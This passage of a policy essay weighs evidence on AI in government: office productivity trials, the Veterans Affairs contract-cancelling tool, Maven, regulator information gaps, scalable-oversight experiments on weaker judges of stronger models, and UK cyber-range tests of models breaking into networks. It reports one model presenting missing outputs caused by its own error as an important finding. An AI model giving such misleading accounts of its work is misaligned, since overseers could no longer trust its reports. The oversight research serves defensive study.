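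Trials elsewhere have similar weaknesses. Australia ran a six-month Copilot trial in 2024 with more than 7,600 staff. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) reports that 69 percent of the people surveyed thought they worked faster and 61 percent thought their work was better. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 state employees, who reported saving 95 minutes a day. That is far more than in the British result, but it counts only the days on which they used the tool. An official at the US State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 24 minutes a working day, which is very close to the British figure (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). This similarity is limited reassurance, because staff in both countries may well overestimate their savings.

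Apart from the State Department's estimate, all these results come from products of 2024 and early 2025, so they are out of date as a guide to what AI can do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 36 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024, and still wasn't the top model. The same trial today might find much larger savings. The findings about people, such as who answers a survey and what they do with a spare half hour, should stay relevant for longer.

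### Minutes saved and work done

Britain's Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the cross-government experiment, studied its own users more closely. It gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it analysed 300 diaries in which users recorded, over one week, how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

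The department then made an unusual and sensible correction by counting time as a loss if people threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because they had Copilot. The average saving on data analysis fell from two hours per task to 36 minutes. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because people were making pictures that nobody needed. The saving on drafting documents fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

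The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
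| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With eleven participants, one unusually good or bad analyst could produce any of these gaps. But the slides illustrate what a survey misses. Respondents in the cross-government trial said Copilot saved them 19 minutes on presentations. Someone who made slides like those in the table could honestly report a saving, even if a colleague then spent longer than that correcting them. In the spreadsheet task, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although diary-keepers had reported large savings on data analysis.

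An office can save time, even by an accurate measure, without getting more work done. If 100 officials each save 26 minutes a day, the office gains about 43 hours, almost the working time of six people. But that time is spread across 100 people in small pieces, so a manager can't easily use it in place of six caseworkers. Some of the department's users spent the time they saved on strategic work or training, and some took a lunchtime walk. The department found no robust evidence that productivity had risen, though it had collected little data on this. The six non-users it consulted hadn't noticed any improvement in their colleagues' productivity either.

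When AI saves officials time on a task, the public benefits only if that task was holding up the work. Suppose a planning application waits three weeks for a site visit and then needs a one-hour report. Using AI to cut the report to ten minutes barely shortens the applicant's wait, even if the planning officer is pleased with the tool. Finding out whether AI makes an office more productive requires counting finished applications, measuring how long they took and checking whether the decisions were right.

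### What current models can do

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study from November 2026 by the research organisation METR, measured output directly, although not in government. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI run faster. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

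The pilot's result was the program's running time, so it didn't depend on anyone's estimate. The result supports the argument that it matters whether an agency has this year's model or last year's, at least for technical staff. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adopting AI at all.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its normal work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a model had to score 100 percent on a task before Epoch would hand it over. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

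A model that scores 65 percent may have passed the easy items and failed the hard ones, so the score doesn't show how much of the work it has done. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A busy official might miss such a mistake because the report would look complete and its numbers would be real.

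In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. An agency choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed a large difference. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

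Epoch's work is more like that of a policy unit or a statistics office than a benefits office, where tasks are more repetitive and rules more explicit. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, so they might do better in a benefits office. They are also improving quickly. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate it.

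A model that falls short of the standard can still save time if checking is cheap. The saving on each task is roughly:

minutes saved = time by hand − time with AI − time to check − (failure rate × time to redo)

A briefing might take an official 60 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes with AI plus 15 minutes of checking. If one draft in ten is so bad that the official has to start again by hand, that adds an average of 6 minutes per briefing, so AI saves 60 − 10 − 15 − 6 = 29 minutes. If half the drafts are that bad, it saves only 5 minutes. Skipping the check appears to save another 15 minutes per briefing, but the bad drafts then go to the minister.

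### A contract review written in two days

None of the office trials tested AI on a decision about a claimant or a supplier. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used AI for such decisions in 2025, in much the kind of rush Vaintrob had warned about.

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, arrived at the department on 17 March. He had no experience in government or health care. By his second day he had written the first version of an AI tool to pick out contracts the department could cancel, ProPublica reported after obtaining the code.

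The tool used a language model to extract basic facts about each contract, such as its number and value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that could be cancelled. In both steps, the model received only about the first 2,500 words of the contract. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database.

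Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he didn't explain what a hospital needs to provide that care. The model marked internet services for cancellation because they were several steps removed from patients. It also marked the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had failed to extract any facts about that contract and had assumed the work was administrative.

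DOGE's corrections made the tool more likely to flag too many contracts. ProPublica found that the only clarifications in the instructions that related to past errors dealt with the model flagging too few. If people correct a system only when it flags too little, it will flag more with every revision, however good the model is.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The department said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each one before any cancellation, and Lavingia said they had corrected the values that were wrong. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts in all and complained that the department's lists were incomplete. Without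 a full list, outsiders can't tell how many cancellations resulted from the tool or how many were mistakes. ProPublica also reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

Supporters of fast adoption can fairly point out that Lavingia used an outdated model because it was the one the department had under contract. A better model would have read whole contracts and made fewer errors about their values, but it would still have lacked information about which contracts a hospital depends on, because nobody had provided it.

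The case supports Vaintrob's warning about haste more than it supports the remedy of starting early. The department already had experience with AI, but that didn't help, because DOGE gave the job to Lavingia, an outsider who had two days to do it. Early adoption protects an agency from a rush only if the staff who have learned from it have the authority to slow newcomers down. The human reviews before Lavingia arrived were also flawed. Some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters.

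### Fewer people to check the work

The department's defence relied on human review, but some agencies doubt they can keep it up. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff cuts had left too few people. Will quotes him as wanting AI agents to "do the work, and then report back to us".

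Rojas proposed giving agents as few privileges as possible and letting them run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, managed the risks and monitored the tools continuously. These are good precautions against an agent that damages a computer system or reaches data it shouldn't, but they do little about one that gets a farmer's loan application wrong while staying within its permissions, because network monitoring would show nothing unusual. Rojas works in IT security and may not have had such decisions in mind. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people in the loop.

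His complaint is awkward for both camps. Adoption is supposed to help a stretched agency cope with fewer staff, but an agency that cuts staff before it adopts AI has nobody to check whether the AI works. For some tasks, a proper check takes almost as long as the work. To be sure that a summary has left out nothing important, an official has to read the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. A tired official will skim it instead, and advocates of restraint are right that this hardly counts as review.

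An agency could have a second model do the checking, which may catch arithmetic slips and missing documents cheaply. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model is a poor judge of its own mistakes and perhaps those of closely related models. Having people thoroughly check a random sample is cheaper and more reliable. If an office handles 10,000 routine cases a month, five officials who each review 20 cases carefully will get a fair estimate of the error rate, which 10,000 quick approvals would not provide. Sampling doesn't correct mistakes in the cases left unchecked, so it suits errors that an office can easily reverse.

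Federal records don't show whether such checks happen. US agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025, and Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Agencies may have tested these systems anyway, but without that information the public can't tell whether AI has improved the decisions that matter most to people, and the history of wrongful benefit debts is a reason not to assume that it has.

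### Maven and the Minab school strike

The armed forces have the most dramatic claim to faster work. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams would have been working at once, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target.

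One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026.

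Until it does, nobody outside can say how much AI contributed. The explanations in the press could all be true, but each would call for a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, planners working by hand from the same file could have made the same mistake, and the remedy is better intelligence. If officers ignored warnings, the failure was in command. Over-reliance on AI would mean people trusted a recommendation they would have questioned from a colleague, or approved targets faster than they could check them.

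Speed could have made any of these worse, because a slower campaign gives people more time to notice that a building is a school. To judge whether Maven improved or worsened targeting overall, investigators would need comparable rates of mistaken strikes with and without it. A count of targets struck measures time saved, like Copilot's 26 minutes.

### A trial of decisions

The evidence that AI saves time on drafting and summarising is reasonably good, though the size of the saving is uncertain. The evidence on decisions is thin and consists mostly of failures that journalists uncovered, so it is a poor guide to how often AI helps. There is better evidence for using AI to select firms for inspection, but this involves a narrow prediction that an inspector can check on the spot. It is much harder to check whether AI has judged a disability claim or an asylum application correctly.

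The Department of Veterans Affairs would be a good place to run a proper trial. It receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and takes an average of 130 days to decide one. In March 2025 an official told DOGE that, because of a small pilot of technical improvements, 3 percent of recent claims were decided in under 30 days, and that the department wanted to raise that share to 30 percent and then higher. This figure measures output, which makes it better evidence than a survey. But the quick claims may have been the easy ones, and the official didn't say how many of the decisions were right.

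The department could randomly divide claims among staff working without AI, staff working with it, and an automated process in which people check only a sample. Experienced officials would then decide a random selection of the claims again from scratch, without knowing which group had handled them. The department would also follow appeals and count all the time it spent on each claim, including corrections. If about 10 percent of decisions are wrong now, it would need to recheck roughly 3,200 claims per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent. That is a tiny share of its caseload, although it would need more if it assigned whole offices to each group instead of individual claims.

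Such a trial gets harder to run as adoption spreads, because it needs people who don't yet use the tool. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, soon after its trial ended. An agency in that position could still randomise the order in which offices get each new model or redesigned process. Offices still waiting would serve as the comparison, and none would miss out permanently.

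None of the office trials tested whether using AI makes officials better at regulating it. METR's pilot provides a little indirect evidence, since speeding up a program for training AI is similar to some of the technical work in a government testing institute. The pilot suggests that such an institute would get more done with the newest models, but it doesn't show that using Copilot for office tasks like drafting emails helps officials judge a lab's safety claims.

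The claim that general adoption builds the expertise needed for oversight could be tested fairly cheaply. Researchers could write safety reports for several imaginary models, plant known faults in them, such as a test that was too easy or a result that didn't support its conclusion, and ask three groups of regulators to find the faults. One group would have used AI assistants every day for six months, a second would have spent some of that time learning to run tests on models, and a third would have done neither. If the daily users found no more faults than the third group, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

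## What happens when overseers know less than those they oversee

A company nearly always knows more about its product than the officials who regulate it, because it designed the product, ran the tests and kept the records. Economists call this an information asymmetry. It does little harm while officials can check the company's claims. For example, an inspector who doubts a factory's wastewater report can sample the river. If officials can't check, they have to rely on the company's account, which may leave out faults the company wants to hide.

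Officials may be unable to check a company's claim because the company has withheld the evidence, because nobody in the agency understands it, or because they have two weeks for work that takes six months. Better AI could help with expertise and time, but it can't analyze documents the agency doesn't have. Even if an agency finds a fault, it may decide not to act.

### When breaking a rule pays

SIEPR's *Innovations for environmental compliance*, a 2020 policy brief from a Stanford economics institute, sets out the standard theory of deterrence. A company obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the penalty it can expect for disobeying. In other words, it obeys if:

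chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by skipping a safety test. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must be at least $20 million to deter it. At a 10 percent chance, the fine must be at least $100 million, and at 1 percent, $1 billion. A legal limit on fines therefore sets a minimum detection rate. If the law allows no more than $20 million, an agency that catches fewer than half of such offenders won't deter this company.

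The chance of detection here means the chance that a violation is both detected and punished. Suppose officials examine half of all companies, recognise a violation in 40 percent of the guilty ones they examine, and penalise half of those. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If better tools raised the recognition rate to 80 percent, the overall chance would double to 20 percent, and a $50 million fine would be enough. Penalising every violation they recognise, instead of half, would have the same effect, and better tools would not deter any company if officials never penalised anyone.

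Many regulators examine only a small share of the places they oversee. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces, and it and its state partners can visit less than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Large penalties can partly make up for rare detection. Toyota, for example, forfeited $1.2 billion for concealing vehicle defects after a criminal investigation that involved the Department of Transportation's inspector general. If a company weighs its gain from concealing a defect against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, a penalty of that size would deter it when the gain is up to $600 million at a 50 percent chance of detection, but only up to $120 million at 10 percent.

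The formula is a simplification, because companies respond to the risk they perceive. SIEPR describes a field experiment in which Danish taxpayers reported more income after letters warned them of a likely audit. Norwegian manufacturers who were told to expect more frequent audits didn't reduce their hazardous waste violations, although actual audits cut violations by 15 to 23 percentage points. The manufacturers had received many warnings before and may not have believed this one. The formula also assumes that a company knows it is breaking the rule. An AI lab may not know that its model has a dangerous ability, and a fine can't make it report an ability it hasn't found.

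Knowing about violations isn't enough either. Over eight years, between 60 and 75 percent of the nearly 7,000 major facilities with permits under the US Clean Water Act reported to the regulator that they were not complying with the law.

### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets aircraft manufacturers do some of its checking. Selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, confirm on the FAA's behalf that a design meets FAA rules, while Boeing still pays them. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

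*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had not told pilots that its MCAS software existed. The staff investigated for 18 months, obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. They found that Boeing had also withheld a simulator result in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the result. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

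The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established certification process. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old aircraft model, and the process did not make the authorised representatives independent enough. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash.

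Better tools would have fixed only a small part of this. If the FAA had given it the right files, a language model reading every safety document might have flagged that MCAS relied on a single sensor, but it could not have found a simulator result that Boeing never gave the agency.

It also could not have made FAA managers listen to the agency's own specialists. The committee's staff describe cases in which managers sided with Boeing after those specialists had judged a design potentially unsafe. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 percent of respondents from the FAA's safety organisation believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

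The committee's investigators worked for one party and set out to explain a disaster, so their report doesn't show how often delegation works well. But the inspector general also found that the FAA had understood too little and that Boeing's representatives lacked independence. AI labs resemble Boeing in some ways, because their own staff run most of the safety tests on their models.

### More investigators, but no more investigations

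The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects in cars already on the road. In 2015 the inspector general criticised its data analysis, staff size and training, and use of its legal powers, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). NHTSA's investigative divisions and two supporting divisions then grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021.

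The number of investigations hardly changed. NHTSA opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five deeper engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and four a year from 2018 to 2021. The Department of Transportation OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examined 35 investigations and found that 33 had missed the agency's own time targets. Preliminary evaluations, which are supposed to take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days in the sample from 2018 and 2019. The average in the 2021 sample was 296 days, but half of that sample was still open, so the final average would be higher.

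NHTSA's deputy administrator replied that missing internal deadlines did not make the agency's safety work insufficient, because it holds manufacturers accountable without waiting for investigations to close (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes*, 2023). This is a reasonable point. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations of all kinds, often because manufacturers agreed to a recall first. Counting investigations therefore understates what the extra staff achieved. Still, if a manufacturer won't agree to a recall, a slow investigation leaves people driving dangerous cars.

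NHTSA's problems are much better suited to AI than the FAA's were. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints, and 32,482 of them, about 130 every working day, needed closer review. A model could group complaints about the same fault and flag the most serious for an investigator. The auditors found that 41 percent of records, including some about fires and fuel leaks, lacked the score NHTSA uses to prioritize issues. Staff blamed some delays on the time leaders needed to word refusals tactfully, which any current chat assistant could help with.

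Other delays were management problems. In April 2021 a manufacturer asked for more time to answer NHTSA's questions. Leaders agreed that month but didn't tell the investigator, who drafted the necessary memo only in October, four months after the original due date. The agency also kept its evidence in several computer systems, which an AI tool would have to search, and had failed to connect them because of problems with contractors, staffing and money.

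NHTSA could test how much AI helps by randomly assigning incoming complaints to investigators who use it or to investigators who don't, then comparing how many real defects each group finds and how quickly.

### Drug approvals and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more information about the drugs it reviews than the FAA had about MCAS, because companies can't sell a new drug without its approval and must submit their trial results to get it. But an application can run to 100,000 pages, and the agency's difficulty is finding time to review it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. In the period researchers have studied most, the deadline for a standard drug was 10 months.

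Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with those approved at other times. The FDA found errors in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the researchers' corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15 percent were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons or received the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

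These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few data errors could change the result noticeably. Removing four of the 13 would reduce the first group's rate from 15 to about 10 percent. The comparison also can't rule out that drugs approved near a deadline were already riskier or harder to assess.

Later research has left the dispute open. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the link again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which covered a longer period and used more measures of safety. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this work left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. Their own analysis found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer,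 but Carpenter also had a published result to defend.

Research by other groups partly supports Carpenter's side. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported on a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, in which approvals near a deadline again had a higher rate of later safety problems. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together approved 18.6 percent of their drugs in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Drugs approved just before such deadlines had more reported adverse effects, even after adjusting for disease type and other differences. The researchers could not measure how many patients benefited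 from getting a drug sooner, so they don't conclude that faster approval is worse overall.

If deadlines do cause mistakes, AI might help by reading trial data faster. But Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens late in the review, when officials discuss a drug's risks and decide how to warn doctors about them. AI that shortened the reading would protect patients only if reviewers could spend the time saved on that discussion. If Congress or the drug companies demanded an earlier deadline instead, reviewers would be as rushed as before. In 2008, Carpenter's team recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times.

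### Inspectors with better predictions

The evidence that software can improve oversight is stronger in environmental and workplace regulation. Under the Clean Water Act, American regulators are responsible for more than 300,000 facilities but inspect fewer than 10 percent of them in a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. Better choices about which facilities to inspect could therefore help a great deal.

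Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, trained a model on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail the next one. They estimated that inspecting the riskiest facilities could uncover more than seven times as many violations as current practice. The estimate fell to about twice as many when they gave every facility some chance of inspection and accounted for differences in state budgets. The lower figure is more useful to a real agency, because companies that know they will never be inspected have little reason to comply, and the federal government can't easily send one state's inspectors to another.

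Counting violations doesn't show whether inspections make workers safer. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, could measure how inspections affected injuries because OSHA had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (9 percent) over the next five years. They then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and concluded that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

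Both studies estimate gains by applying a model to past data, so neither shows what happens when inspectors follow its advice. A field test at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does. E&E Lab had built a model to predict hazardous waste violations, but officials weren't convinced by its results on historical data, so the lab proposed a contest between inspections chosen by the model and those chosen by EPA staff. The model found 82 percent more serious violators at no extra cost, according to the lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*. A full independent account would be more convincing, since the lab is reporting on its own model and describes these as results to date. But the EPA was impressed enough to plan a national targeting centre.

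These gains can't go straight into the deterrence formula, because a model redirects inspections instead of adding more. If inspectors find 82 percent more violators, the average chance of detection rises from 10 to about 18 percent, and the fine needed to offset a $10 million gain falls from $100 million to $55 million. But the chance rises for companies the model rates as risky and falls for the others, and a company that learns which factors the model uses might be able to appear safe. Some random inspections limit that problem and give the agency fresh data on places the model would not have selected.

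All this supports giving regulators good analytical tools, but those tools needn't be frontier AI. The models used to choose which sites to inspect are older and much simpler than a language model, and they depend on years of records about thousands of similar sites. AI regulators have a handful of leading labs to watch and already know which ones to inspect. They need to look more deeply into each company, and a model that ranks targets can't do that.

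### Weaker models judging stronger ones

AI researchers study a related problem called scalable oversight, which is how a person or model can supervise a more capable system. In experiments, they can change the capability gap between supervisor and system while keeping the task the same, which nobody can do with a real regulator.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about a story they could not read. Two language models that had the text argued for opposite answers. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

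Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this to mathematics, programming and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge hears from only one model, which argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy on every kind of task. It was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was less capable than the debaters.

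For governments, debate is therefore more promising when officials lack access to evidence than when they lack expertise. An official who hears only from the company is much like the judge in consultancy, so hearing also from a rival, a whistleblower or an outside tester should help. But an argument between experts may not help an official who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' scores:

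weaker player's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

An overseer rated equal to its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning. That chance falls to 24 percent when the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to 9 percent at 400 points. Models of different strengths played four games that pitted an overseer against a stronger opponent: a debate, a party game with hidden roles, a search for deliberate flaws in computer code, and a war game. The researchers found that a model's skill at oversight generally rises with its overall ability, but at a different rate in each game.

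They then used these curves to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. For an overall gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in the debate and only 9 to 14 percent in the other games. The estimated success rates fell further as the supervised systems became stronger.

These figures are estimates from fitted curves and artificial games, and the models are now far out of date, so they don't show a government's chance of catching a dangerous model. The wide spread between games is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that the same gap in ability can matter much more for some kinds of oversight than for others. A government that adopts new models a year late could therefore review a company's written safety policy just as well but be much worse at finding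 a flaw in its code.

### From models to institutions

Governments have powers that the judges in these experiments lack. A judge in a debate has to decide from what the debaters choose to present, but a regulator can demand the original records, question engineers under oath and delay a product until it gets an answer. It can also spend months on a decision that a model makes in seconds. The American and British governments have testing bodies that can examine some models directly. Checking is often easier than inventing, so a regulator can see that a company skipped a test without having staff who could build a frontier model.

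A government can also use AI to help oversee AI, which narrows the gap in ability between its staff and the systems they oversee. If officials have the same model as the public, the lab may still have a more capable one internally. Officials would also be relying on a tool from a company they might be investigating, so they would need a model from at least one other supplier to check its answers.

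Institutions are worse placed than the judges in other ways. The experiments reward judges for finding the truth, while an FAA manager could overrule an engineer who finds a fault. Judges also look at every case, but an agency may never examine some of its cases. The researchers know the right answers and can count the judges' mistakes, but a regulator may not learn that it has missed something until people get hurt.

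A better test would use real examiners and realistic evidence. Researchers could ask an AI company for the safety records of several old models, insert faults into some of them, and randomly divide experienced examiners into four groups. Two groups would use the latest AI and two would use a model a year older. Within each pair, one group would see the company's summary, and the other would see the full test records and could question the staff who ran the tests. If the newest model helped examiners find many more faults whether or not they had the full records, oversight agencies would have a strong reason to keep up with the frontier. If access to the full records and staff helped much more than the newer model did, governments should work on securing that access first.

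That experiment could not measure whether a government is willing to act on what it finds. To learn that, researchers would have to study real cases and record who discovered each serious fault in an AI system, when officials learned of it and what they did next. If officials usually learned too late, they need better access, more expertise or more time. If they usually knew in time and did nothing, AI tools are unlikely to help much.

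## What government testing of frontier models shows

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models before release. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so both depend on agreements with the labs. They differ in funding, stability and how much they publish, and comparing them gives some idea of what good oversight requires.

### Two testers with unequal budgets

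CAISSI, the American centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 it got a new director who left within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has been acting director since. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

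Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice its current annual budget.

AISI supplements civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance", which makes up about half of what its researchers earn. Its advertisement *Cyber Security researcher*, reposted by Tech Nation, offers between £65,000 and £145,000, with a basic salary of only £68,770 at the top level. Leading labs can pay much more, but AISI has still hired from them. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI,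 Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

AISI is legally a research organisation inside the science department, DSIT, not a regulator, so a company that disliked its findings could refuse to give it the next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, it has a reason to be tactful with them.

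Critics fear that CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House could let officials alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. AISI presents similar access as an attraction in a 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which promises recruits "direct lines to No. 10". A link to the head of government doesn't by itself make a tester weak. Publication is a better sign of independence, because outsiders can see whether a tester still releases findings that embarrass a company or a minister. AISI publishes its findings, though Britain also accepts help from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new government biosecurity lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*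 (2026), while the government is investing £100 million.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

In its best-known recent work, AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, poorly defended company network with a weak spot that AISI planted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

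AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time AISI did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one in a network that experts had tried to make secure.

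AISI tested three OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its technical report on the range.

| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
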